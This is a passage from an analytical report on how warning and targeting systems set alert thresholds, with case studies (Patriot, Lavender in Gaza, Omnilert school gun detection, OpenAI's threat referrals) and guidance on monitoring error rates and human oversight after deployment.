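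The 82% also averages over two kinds of target. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the only "anti-radiation missile" that US crews engaged was the Tornado. Tightening the criteria for that category would not have prevented any correct engagements in this campaign, although nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not substantially lengthen their training. He doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then step in within seconds. *Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the responsibility on procurement officials and contractors,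 who made decisions about the software without enough contact with the soldiers who would use it.

One British change, recommended by the RAF's reviewing commander, was to modify the Tornado so that its crew would get a warning whenever the identification equipment failed. This helps a battery tell friendly aircraft from missiles, which raises d′ and avoids trading false alarms for misses.

### Gaza: disputed reports of a 10% error rate

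Patriot crews at least believed a missile was coming towards them. When software selects individuals for planned strikes, operators can usually wait, and a false alarm can kill someone who posed no threat, along with anyone nearby.

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and those with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The intelligence officers who described this were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

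According to a passage of the investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database, officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none. One source said officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the target was male.

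The 10% must be a share of the people marked, rather than a false-alarm rate. Gaza has more than 2 million people, and wrongly marking 10% of them would have produced a list of over 200,000. On a list of 37,000, a 10% error rate means about 3,700 people wrongly marked. (That is not the number wrongly killed, which would depend on how many the army struck, and it leaves out bystanders.)

If commanders accepted this error rate, they also accepted a ratio between the harms of the two errors. The average person on the list had a 90% chance of being a militant, so the least certain cases had a lower chance. By the threshold rule, striking everyone on the list makes sense only if wrongly killing someone is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive.

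The reported 20-second check could do little to correct the errors. It would remove women from the list, but nearly every wrongly marked man would stay on it, because the check added no evidence about whether he was a militant. Reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 200 hours at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each, or roughly 18 people working for a year. An army could staff the longer review, so if the report is right, choosing the short one meant valuing speed over avoiding wrongful deaths.

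#### The military's reply

The Israeli military disputes this description. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. According to ABC 17 News, it also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own directives. It has since repeated that people make the decisions, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

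The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database becomes a target list if officers adopt its scores, and an analyst can formally approve each target in 20 seconds. Judging the military's account requires knowing how often analysts rejected people the system had marked, and how long they took. The account would be credible if they rejected about one in ten after studying the intelligence, but if they rejected almost nobody, they were not correcting the system's errors.

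#### Later accounts and the demand for targets

Accounts published in 2026 add detail but do not settle the dispute. *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (+972, 2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

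Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026) summarises that investigation. Two days into the bombing, the chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had hit 15,000 targets, about twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war, or roughly three times as many a day.

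If this is accurate, it suggests a cause of error that the threshold formula leaves out. When leaders demand a certain number of targets, staff have to lower the threshold until they have enough, whatever the harm from each error. Suppose there are 30,000 militants among a million people, and a system distinguishes them very well, with a d′ of 3. On the normal-curve model, about 3% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are not militants. Doubling the list to 20,000 raises that share to 13%, and more than one in five of the people added are not militants. The model is the same, but the extra targets are much worse than the average suggests. (These figures are invented and do not estimate Lavender's accuracy.)

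### Gun detection: one gun missed and one bag of crisps flagged

Omnilert is software that looks for guns in video from ordinary security cameras. Two American school districts that used it had opposite failures in 2025.

In January, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot dead a 16-year-old girl in the cafeteria and then killed himself. Omnilert raised no alert. The school district said the gun was too far from a camera for the software to get an accurate reading. The software later raised an alert over the guns of police officers who came to help.

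A lower threshold would probably not have prevented this miss. If no camera has a usable view of a gun, the software has nothing to score, and a more sensitive setting only produces more false alarms where the cameras can see. A vendor's quoted detection rate for guns in clear images also excludes such cases. To estimate the true hit rate, a school would have to multiply that rate by the share of incidents in which a camera gets a good view in time. If the software recognises 95% of visible guns but a camera gets a good view in time in only half of incidents, the hit rate is about 48%.

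The other failure happened on 20 October, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, aged 16, had been eating Doritos after football practice. The Baltimore Banner reports that several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the empty bag.

#### How the cancellation got lost

The district had a human check to prevent exactly this. As East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* explains, trained safety staff review every alert immediately. If they validate it, they call the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. The staff got this one right, as the times in Particle News' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos* show:

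| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports it |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

The principal did not know about the cancellation, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. AFRO reports that she told the school's resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who called the county police. According to ABC 17 News, the police later described the call as "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". From that description, the officers who responded could not have known that the report began with software, or that trained staff had already checked the image and rejected it.

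In the two-stage systems described earlier, the second check decides whether anyone acts. Here, the principal could act on the first alert without waiting for the second check or hearing its result. Suppose a district has 1,000 false alerts a year, and its staff correctly cancel 980 and send the other 20 to the police. If principals miss 5% of the cancellations and report those alerts, the police get another 49 calls. The district would prevent more false calls by making sure principals see the cancellations than by eliminating reviewers' mistakes.

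A large camera network can easily produce that many alerts. Baltimore County's system uses over 7,000 cameras, so even one false alert per camera every ten years would mean about 700 a year.

Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The company and the school district both said the system had worked as designed. That may be true of the software, which passes doubtful images to a person, but the whole arrangement was meant to avoid sending armed police to an unarmed child. The district promised annual retraining and clearer rules for alerts outside school hours. The Baltimore Banner quotes Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, as saying that really bad events have "multiple failure points". None of the announced changes altered the threshold, which seems right, since staff had caught the false alarm within two minutes.

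### Threat referral: the account OpenAI did not report

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated monitoring and its staff found conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided not to because it judged that the account did not meet its threshold for referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

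This threshold has two conditions, and the second, imminence, may have mattered more than the first. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it may well not have been imminent in June. Staff could have applied the rule correctly and still missed the case. Early sepsis alerts raise the same problem when the time limit is short. A company that wants to identify attackers months ahead has to drop or loosen the imminence requirement, and it will then report many people who are only angry, frightened or writing fiction.

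The ban closed that account, but the attacker opened another, which OpenAI discovered only after the killings. Banning a user without telling anyone else therefore unintentionally removes some of the evidence that could have changed the decision.

OpenAI later loosened its criteria so staff could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and promised to get better at spotting banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

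#### The case against a lower threshold

The main objection to reporting more users, which OpenAI had itself raised, is that police who turn up unannounced can frighten young people and their families, and that reporting private conversations invades privacy. The Kenwood case shows that the harm from police visits can be serious. Police who hear that someone may be armed may arrive with their guns drawn, and a person in a mental-health crisis may react badly. If users expect a company to report them, some will stop talking about violent thoughts, including people who might have accepted advice to get help.

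Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 100 accounts to police, including one of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 2,000, including three of the five. The looser rule catches two more attackers but also refers about 1,900 more people who would have harmed nobody. If each attack would kill four people and police prevent a quarter of the attacks they hear about, the looser rule saves an average of two more lives a year than the strict one. Those gains would be outweighed if police contact killed more than about one in 950 of the extra people referred.

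Police contact is probably much less deadly than that, so on these invented figures the looser rule would lead to fewer deaths. But that result depends heavily on how often a referral prevents an attack, which is hard to measure, and it leaves out the fear and loss of privacy that the other 1,900 people would suffer. Police time is also limited, so a force that receives 20 times as many referrals may look less carefully at each one, including the three that matter.

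### What a single case can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular failure can happen. The F-18 case showed that an order to prepare could launch a missile. Kenwood gave every school with a similar system reason to check whether principals receive cancellations as reliably as alerts. Averages probably would not have revealed either problem.

A case cannot show how often the failure happens, because it leaves out the occasions on which the same rule did no harm. In Guam, 18 nuisance alarms a day over the two and a half years of the restriction would have come to about 16,000. Set against 228 deaths, that is about 70 nuisance alarms per life, which seems a bargain. But this airport is in the calculation only because an aircraft crashed there. If the FAA had suppressed the warning at nine similar airports without a crash, the figure would be ten times as high. (It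 might still be worth it, but the crash alone could not tell us.)

#### Hindsight bias

Hawley accuses the Army's inquiry of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once the outcome is known. The inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers ready, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley replies that the crews in both incidents did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

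This bias affects thresholds because inquiries usually follow deaths. Investigators study the ignored clues after a fatal miss and ask for a lower threshold, but they ask for a higher one after a fatal false alarm. The FAA restored its warning after a crash, the Air Force almost entirely stopped Patriot from firing after two false alarms, and OpenAI loosened its criteria after a massacre. Each change reduced the risk of the error that had just occurred, but there was no inquiry for the people whom the opposite error might harm.

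The system in the earlier table with a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 99 misses 16% of events even at its best threshold. An organisation that lowered its threshold after each miss would soon be giving far too many alarms, and might then raise the threshold too far after the first death from a false alarm.

In that table, the strictest threshold misses 56% of events, 3.5 times as many as the best one, so a miss in a randomly chosen event is some evidence that the threshold is too strict. But an inquiry that opens only after a miss would find one whichever threshold was in use. To judge the threshold, investigators would also need to look at the events the system caught.

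One good test of whether an inquiry's criticism is only hindsight is whether anybody pointed out the problem beforehand, as happened with both Guam and Patriot. In 1989 an airliner hit power cables near Kansas City, in an area where the FAA had suppressed the same altitude warning to reduce false alerts. The NTSB then asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and accepted its response in January 1994, the same month that the FAA delivered the software that silenced the warning at Guam. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of automatic air defence, and a member of the Army's inquiry later told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

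OpenAI's assurance that its new rules would have caught the Tumbler Ridge account is weaker evidence, because the company chose those rules with that account in mind. A fairer test would mix the attacker's June 2025 conversations with several hundred others that had worried reviewers but led to no known violence. Staff who did not know which conversations were the attacker's would then decide whom to refer to the police. If they referred the attacker but also half of the others, the company would at least know how many people the police would visit under its new threshold.

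## Monitoring error rates after deployment

Inquiries usually start after someone has died, but routine monitoring can catch a failing warning system earlier. Organisations need it even if they keep the same threshold, because error rates will not stay at the levels they approved before launch.

### Why the approved rates do not last

The base rate can change after deployment. Infections come and go with the seasons, and Cazares points out that estimates of how common a threat is can vary over time and from place to place. The model can also get better at separating events from non-events, or get worse when a laboratory changes its equipment, doctors start recording symptoms differently or someone moves a camera. Staff adjust their compliance and reliance with experience, as the experiments on trust showed.

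These changes can look alike to staff on the ward. The table starts with the earlier system, which has a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1% and the threshold that suits a cost ratio of 99. At the start, staff act on 90% of its true warnings and do nothing when it gives no warning. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if the event becomes half as common, if events start getting lower scores so that d′ falls to 1.5, or if staff act on fewer true warnings.

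| | At launch | Event half as common | Model gets worse | Staff respond less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 1,655 | 1,620 | 1,640 | 1,655 |
| Model's hit rate | 84% | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| PPV | 5.1% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| True warnings acted on | 90% | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Joint miss rate | 24% | 24% | 38% | 38% |

The number of warnings hardly changes, because nearly all of them are false alarms. If the model got worse, a hospital that tracked only its alert count would see a 1% drop while the joint miss rate rose from 24% to 38%. The last two columns show the same joint miss rate, but one hospital has to repair its model and the other has to find out why its staff stopped responding.

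A fall in the base rate does not worsen the error rates at first, but it halves the PPV, which may lower compliance later. It also doubles β*, so the hospital should make its threshold stricter.

A change in the mix of patients can also alter a model's overall error rates, even if its error rates within each group stay the same. In the Boston sepsis study, Tuttle and colleagues found that the same threshold caught 35% of cases in patients under 34 and 67% in those over 69. The false-alarm rates in these groups were 0.8% and 32%. If the share of patients over 69 rose from 24% to 40%, perhaps because a nearby hospital closed, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 12% to about 16%. A hospital should therefore track error rates for each large group of patients as well as overall.

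### Telling the causes apart

Model scores are the quickest evidence, because the system produces one for every case. A sudden shift in all the scores suggests that the data have changed, for instance if a laboratory has started reporting results in new units. But scores are a poor guide to the base rate of a rare event. If the event in the example became twice as common, the share of cases above the threshold would rise only from 16.6% to 17.2%.

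Verified outcomes take longer to collect but can distinguish a change in the base rate from a change in the model. If the event has become rarer and the model is unchanged, the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same and only the PPV falls. If the model has become worse at separating events from non-events, d′ falls.

Override rates and response times show changes in how staff react to warnings. Response times may show them earlier, because in the gauge experiment, frequent false alarms slowed students' responses to true alarms much more than they reduced agreement with those alarms. Slower responses can also mean the ward is short of nurses, so the hospital should record staffing and recent alarm numbers alongside response times.

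### The overseer also has a threshold

The total override rate is hard to interpret because it combines correct overrides of false alarms with mistaken overrides of true ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as a separate detection task, in which the event to detect is an error by the AI. An overseer's sensitivity is how well they tell the AI's errors from its correct outputs, and their response bias is how readily they report an error given some evidence of one. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so an organisation first has to choose a standard of fairness.

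An overseer with a badly placed threshold can make a good system worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical AI, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for doctors. If a doctor reviews 100 of DocBot's yes-or-no diagnoses and overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

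*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold in this kind of checking. The formula is the same as the one for β*, except that the odds that an output is correct replace the odds against an event. If both errors are equally harmful, the doctor should override DocBot only when her evidence favours an error by more than 9 to 1. On the normal-curve model, she would then override 25% of the wrong answers and 1.4% of the right ones, and accuracy would rise to about 91%. The improvement would come from intervening only in the clearest cases, since her ability to spot errors would be unchanged.

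The same calculation can show how staff responses to warnings have changed. Suppose nurses override 60% of false warnings and 10% of true ones in one quarter, then 84% and 30% in the next. Their d′ is about 1.5 in both quarters, so they can still tell true warnings from false ones about as well as before. But they have become more willing to override warnings and now ignore three times the share of true ones, which training them to recognise sepsis would not address.

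(With few events, an observed rate is often 0% or 100%, which makes d′ infinite. A standard correction adds half to the count and one to the total, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.)

Accuracy alone can hide this kind of shift. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with an AI that made no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations less evidence to say the theme was present. This threshold fell significantly between the first ten trials and the last ten in two of the three groups with recommendations, but not for people without them.

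For someone with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, a shift of 0.3 raises the false-alarm rate from 16% to 24% and the hit rate from 84% to 90%. If events and non-events are equally common, accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Benk and Miller's participants were laypeople solving word puzzles for about half an hour, so the shift may be much larger or smaller for nurses. Their result is still a good reason to report misses and false responses separately.

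### Misses that nobody counts

Misses are harder to count after deployment than in a laboratory test, where the researcher knows where the events are, because people mostly investigate the cases that trigger a warning. In Cazares's cargo example, staff load every item that raises no alarm onto the aircraft unopened, including the ten that contain explosives. The airline learns of those misses only if a bomb goes off or somebody finds one by chance.

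Uncounted misses make a system look better than it is and hide its decline. In the table above, the model catches 84 of 100 events at launch and misses 16. If the hospital finds out about only a quarter of the misses, it will record 84 hits and 4 misses, a hit rate of 95%. When the true hit rate falls from 84% to 69%, the recorded rate falls only from 95% to 90%.

Hospitals can find some of the misses by checking whether the system had warned about patients who later were diagnosed with sepsis or died. This takes little effort, but it overlooks events that nobody recognised. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of cases in which the system gave no warning.

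Random audits take a lot of work when events are rare. In the example, only one silent case in 525 is a miss, so a reviewer who read the records of 1,000 silent cases would find about two. Auditing more of the cases just below the threshold is more efficient, because the 41% of silent cases whose scores lie within one standard deviation of the threshold contain 86% of the misses. If the hospital audits one in 10 of those cases and one in 100 of the others, it should count each miss in the first group as 10 misses and each miss in the second as 100.

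The audit should still include some low-scoring cases. At Antioch High School, no camera had a usable view of the gun, and an audit limited to borderline images would not have found that problem.

### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

A correct warning can also look like a false alarm because someone acted on it in time, as when a controller turns an aircraft after a conflict alert. Suppose that staff act on 90% of the 84 true warnings in the example, and that early treatment stops half of those patients from ever meeting the definition of the event. The records will then show 46 true warnings instead of 84. The PPV will appear to be 2.8% rather than 5.1%, and the hit rate 74% rather than 84%.

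When staff respond to a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records, so the system appears less accurate as staff respond better. Retraining the model on these records would teach it to classify patients who needed help as safe.

Sepsis alerts can also produce the opposite error. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who would have recovered anyway, a false alarm can look like a hit. The hospital can't tell from its ordinary records which of the two effects is larger, or whether they cancel out.

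#### Silent trials

A silent trial, like the one in Boston, gives a less biased estimate of the model's own error rates because staff don't see the warnings, so the warnings can't affect outcomes. Staff still treat the patients they are worried about, which prevents some events and can still bias the estimate. A silent trial also can't measure how often staff would follow the warnings.

#### Withheld and delayed alerts

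Withholding some warnings at random would measure what the warnings achieve, but for a deadly event this is hard to justify if the warning probably helps. The objection is weakest at the threshold, where warning and staying silent have equal expected harm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a 1% risk, and withholding a warning from a patient with a 1.25% risk adds an expected harm equal to a quarter of a false alarm. An ethics committee might accept that if it agreed with the ratio, although the result would apply only to borderline patients.

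Delaying an alert by 15 minutes would show how many events staff notice without it. But if each hour's delay in treating sepsis raises mortality by 4%, a 15-minute delay raises it by about 1%, so a hospital should not treat the delay as harmless.

Withholding warnings case by case can also change how people treat the ones they see. In one model that Raji and Liu analyse, people follow an algorithm more readily when it advises them on more of their cases. Suppose a nurse would follow 80% of recommendations if she saw one for every patient, but only 50% if she saw one for every second patient. A trial that withheld half of the recommendations would underestimate the effect of full use. If frequent warnings instead overwhelmed her and she followed fewer of them, the trial would overestimate the effect.

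Raji and Liu therefore suggest assigning whole decision-makers, and not just individual cases, to work with or without advice. For a sepsis alert, that would mean comparing wards. They tested the idea in simulations based on records of a Wisconsin judge's pretrial release decisions. Distributing the advised cases differently changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and very little for another. The simulations assumed that responsiveness to advice changes, so the results are a reason to design trials carefully, but they don't measure how real judges behave.

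#### Seeded cases

Airport software adds fake weapons to X-ray images, which avoids both measurement problems. The software records whether the screener reports each one, so it counts every miss, and then reveals that it was a test. The test event cannot hurt anyone, and no one can prevent it. Inserting some fake weapons with a warning and others without one would also measure compliance and reliance separately.

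Seeded cases measure performance only on the kinds of threat in the software's library, so a screener may do well on them and still miss a new type of bomb. They also make threats seem more common, which can itself reduce misses. A hospital cannot insert a fake patient into a ward, but it can replay old records in a training system or run unannounced drills. Staff who know it is a drill will probably respond better than usual.

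### How many events it takes

Suppose a hospital approved a system with a joint miss rate of 10% and wants to know if the rate has doubled. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of verified events is

n = [1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 69

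If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, 69 events take about 69,000 cases. With 69 events, the hospital should conclude that the rate has risen if it finds 12 or more misses. (The approximation is slightly optimistic. An exact calculation puts the chance of detecting the doubling at 75%, and it takes 78 events to reach 80%.)

The time needed to collect 69 cases depends on how often the event occurs. The three Boston hospitals had 1,049 cases of sepsis in eleven weeks, or 69 about every five days. A maternity unit with 5,000 births a year and one case per 1,000 births would need almost 14 years. Smaller changes take much longer to detect because they require more events, about 1,470 for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%.

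False responses are far quicker to measure. Detecting a rise in the joint false-response rate from 10% to 20% also takes 69 verified cases, but these are non-events, which make up nearly all cases. A manager may therefore have proof within a day that staff are responding to too many false alarms, but wait years to learn whether a stricter threshold is causing deaths. The choice of threshold shouldn't rest on the false-alarm evidence just because it arrives first.

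The 69 events must also be a fair sample of all events, including those that triggered no warning. If the hospital finds its misses by auditing one in ten cases that had no warning, each miss it finds represents ten, and it will need more than 69 events for the same certainty. Seeded cases help a great deal because a manager can insert 69 of them in a month. However, they test only the people and the types of event in the seeds, so they cannot replace real outcomes.

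The monitoring test is also a warning system, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a hit rate of 80%. If the hospital repeats it every quarter on new data, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. The test also has a 20% chance of failing to detect a doubling in missed events, which may be too high when each miss can kill. Raising the hit rate to 90% requires about 101 events.

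### Why a new threshold needs a new test

A silent trial can predict how many warnings a new threshold will produce, but not how people will respond to them. Staff keep habits from the old threshold, which can make a good change look bad or the reverse.

In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 999, staff acted on 20% of warnings at the lowest threshold and 60% at the middle one, so the joint hit rate, the share of events that got a response, was 20% and 50% respectively. If the hospital moves from the lowest threshold to the middle one and staff still act on only 20% of warnings for a while, the joint hit rate first falls to 17% before climbing towards 50%. A manager who judged the change after two weeks might reverse it.

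Moving in the other direction would seem to be a success. Staff used to the middle threshold would still act on 60% of warnings at first, and the joint hit rate would rise from 50% to 59%. It would then sink to 20% as they learned how few of the new warnings were true. (The compliance figures are still invented, but any slow adjustment would produce this pattern.)

The adjustment could take a long time. At COMPOSER's rate of 1.65 alerts a month, about 20% of them true, a nurse would have to wait more than eight months for a 95% chance of receiving at least one true alert. Telling staff the new PPV on the day of the change should shorten the adjustment, but none of the experiments described earlier followed professionals through a change of threshold.

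### A procedure for changing the threshold

The following steps are written for a hospital, but an airport or an air-defence unit could use the same ones.

1. Name one person or committee to own the cost ratio. The owner should answer for both kinds of error, which rules out the vendor and the ward that hears the alarms. They should write down the harm of a miss and the harm of a false response separately, with reasons and a date for review.
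2. Set a limit for the joint miss rate and another for the joint false-response rate. If no threshold can meet both limits, the hospital needs a better model, more staff or a different way of responding.
3. Measure both joint rates under the old threshold, using audits of silent cases and drills. Without this baseline, nobody will be able to tell whether the change helped.
4. Run the new threshold silently beside the old one. Reviewers should read the records of patients whom only one of them flags, since these are the only patients whose advice will change.
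5. Tell operators before the change. The notice should give the date, the reason, the new PPV and hit rate, and the response that the hospital expects. If a warning now means something different, its wording or colour should change too.
6. Start on a few wards chosen at random and leave the others on the old threshold for comparison. Extend the change only when response rates have stopped moving.
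7. Write the conditions for reversal in advance and name someone who can order it at any hour. A technical failure, such as warnings that do not reach the screen, should trigger an immediate return to the old setting. The limits on joint errors should trigger one only after enough verified cases, and the count should restart once responses have settled.
8. Keep the reasons on file and repeat the measurements after six months or a year. The FAA could not explain specifically why it had restricted the altitude warning at Guam.

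Reversing a threshold change doesn't undo what staff have learned from it. If nurses have learned to ignore warnings because the threshold was very low, they may go on ignoring them after the hospital restores the old threshold. The hospital therefore has to notify them again and keep measuring.

### What the rules require

Current laws and standards cover parts of this procedure, but none of the main ones sets a limit on joint error rates.

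| Rule | What it covers | Joint error rates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively | Implied by its purpose, with no measure or limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider must collect data on performance in use | Could be part of the data |
| FDA policy on decision support | Which advice software counts as a medical device | Not covered |
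| FDA pre-approved change plans | Which changes a manufacturer may make later, and how it will test them | Only if the plan includes them |
| IEC 60601-1-8, medical alarms | Priority levels, sounds and lights | Not covered |
| ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, industrial alarms | A purpose and response for every alarm, control of changes, alarm counts | Alarm load, but not misses |

#### The European Union

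Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data-protection supervisor, interprets "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Under that interpretation, which does not bind companies, an organisation would have to measure whether its overseers reduce errors.

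Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether staff know that they tend to trust the system too much and whether there is a stop button. A hospital could pass the checklist even if its nurses ignored every true warning. The auditor could instead watch overseers at work and count how many of the system's errors they catch, but this costs far more and needs specialists. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, but leave open how often to repeat the test after an update. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

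Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including law enforcement and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

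Article 72, on monitoring after launch, has applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. The requirement may have had little effect so far, because the rules the EU postponed include those that define a high-risk system. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. That template would be a good place to ask for joint error rates.

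These duties will not apply to many systems for years. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect, and it is unclear whether a new threshold would count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Act excludes purely military systems. Its oversight and monitoring articles do not apply directly to aircraft or, since the 2026 amendments, to machinery, for which the EU has to write equivalent rules.

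#### The United States

Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance treated time-critical alarms, including those for sepsis, as devices because a doctor may have no time for such a review. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. The policy determines which products the FDA reviews but does not require hospitals to measure whether doctors actually review the advice.

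Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get future changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes each change, its possible risks and how the manufacturer will test it. A manufacturer could include a range of thresholds, which would let a hospital adjust its setting without a new application. But manufacturers can plan to test only the model, and such tests would not detect the delayed changes in compliance described above. The FDA could address this by asking for a test of how people respond whenever a plan allows the threshold to change.

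#### Alarm standards

The main standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and specifies how each rank should sound and look. It does not limit how many alarms can be false. In 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to manage alarms as a safety goal, which includes deciding who may change the settings.

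The standards for chemical plants and refineries, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, come closest to the procedure above. They call for every alarm to have a written reason and an expected operator response, and for changes to be formally approved. They also give a benchmark of roughly one alarm every ten minutes per operator. A plant could meet that benchmark by setting thresholds so strict that it missed real dangers, so the alarm count should be read alongside a measured miss rate.

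Until regulators ask for joint error rates, a hospital can secure the data in its contract with the vendor. The hospital needs every score (including those below the threshold), the time each warning appeared, and the right to run an old version silently beside a new one. It has to collect the staff's responses and the verified outcomes itself.
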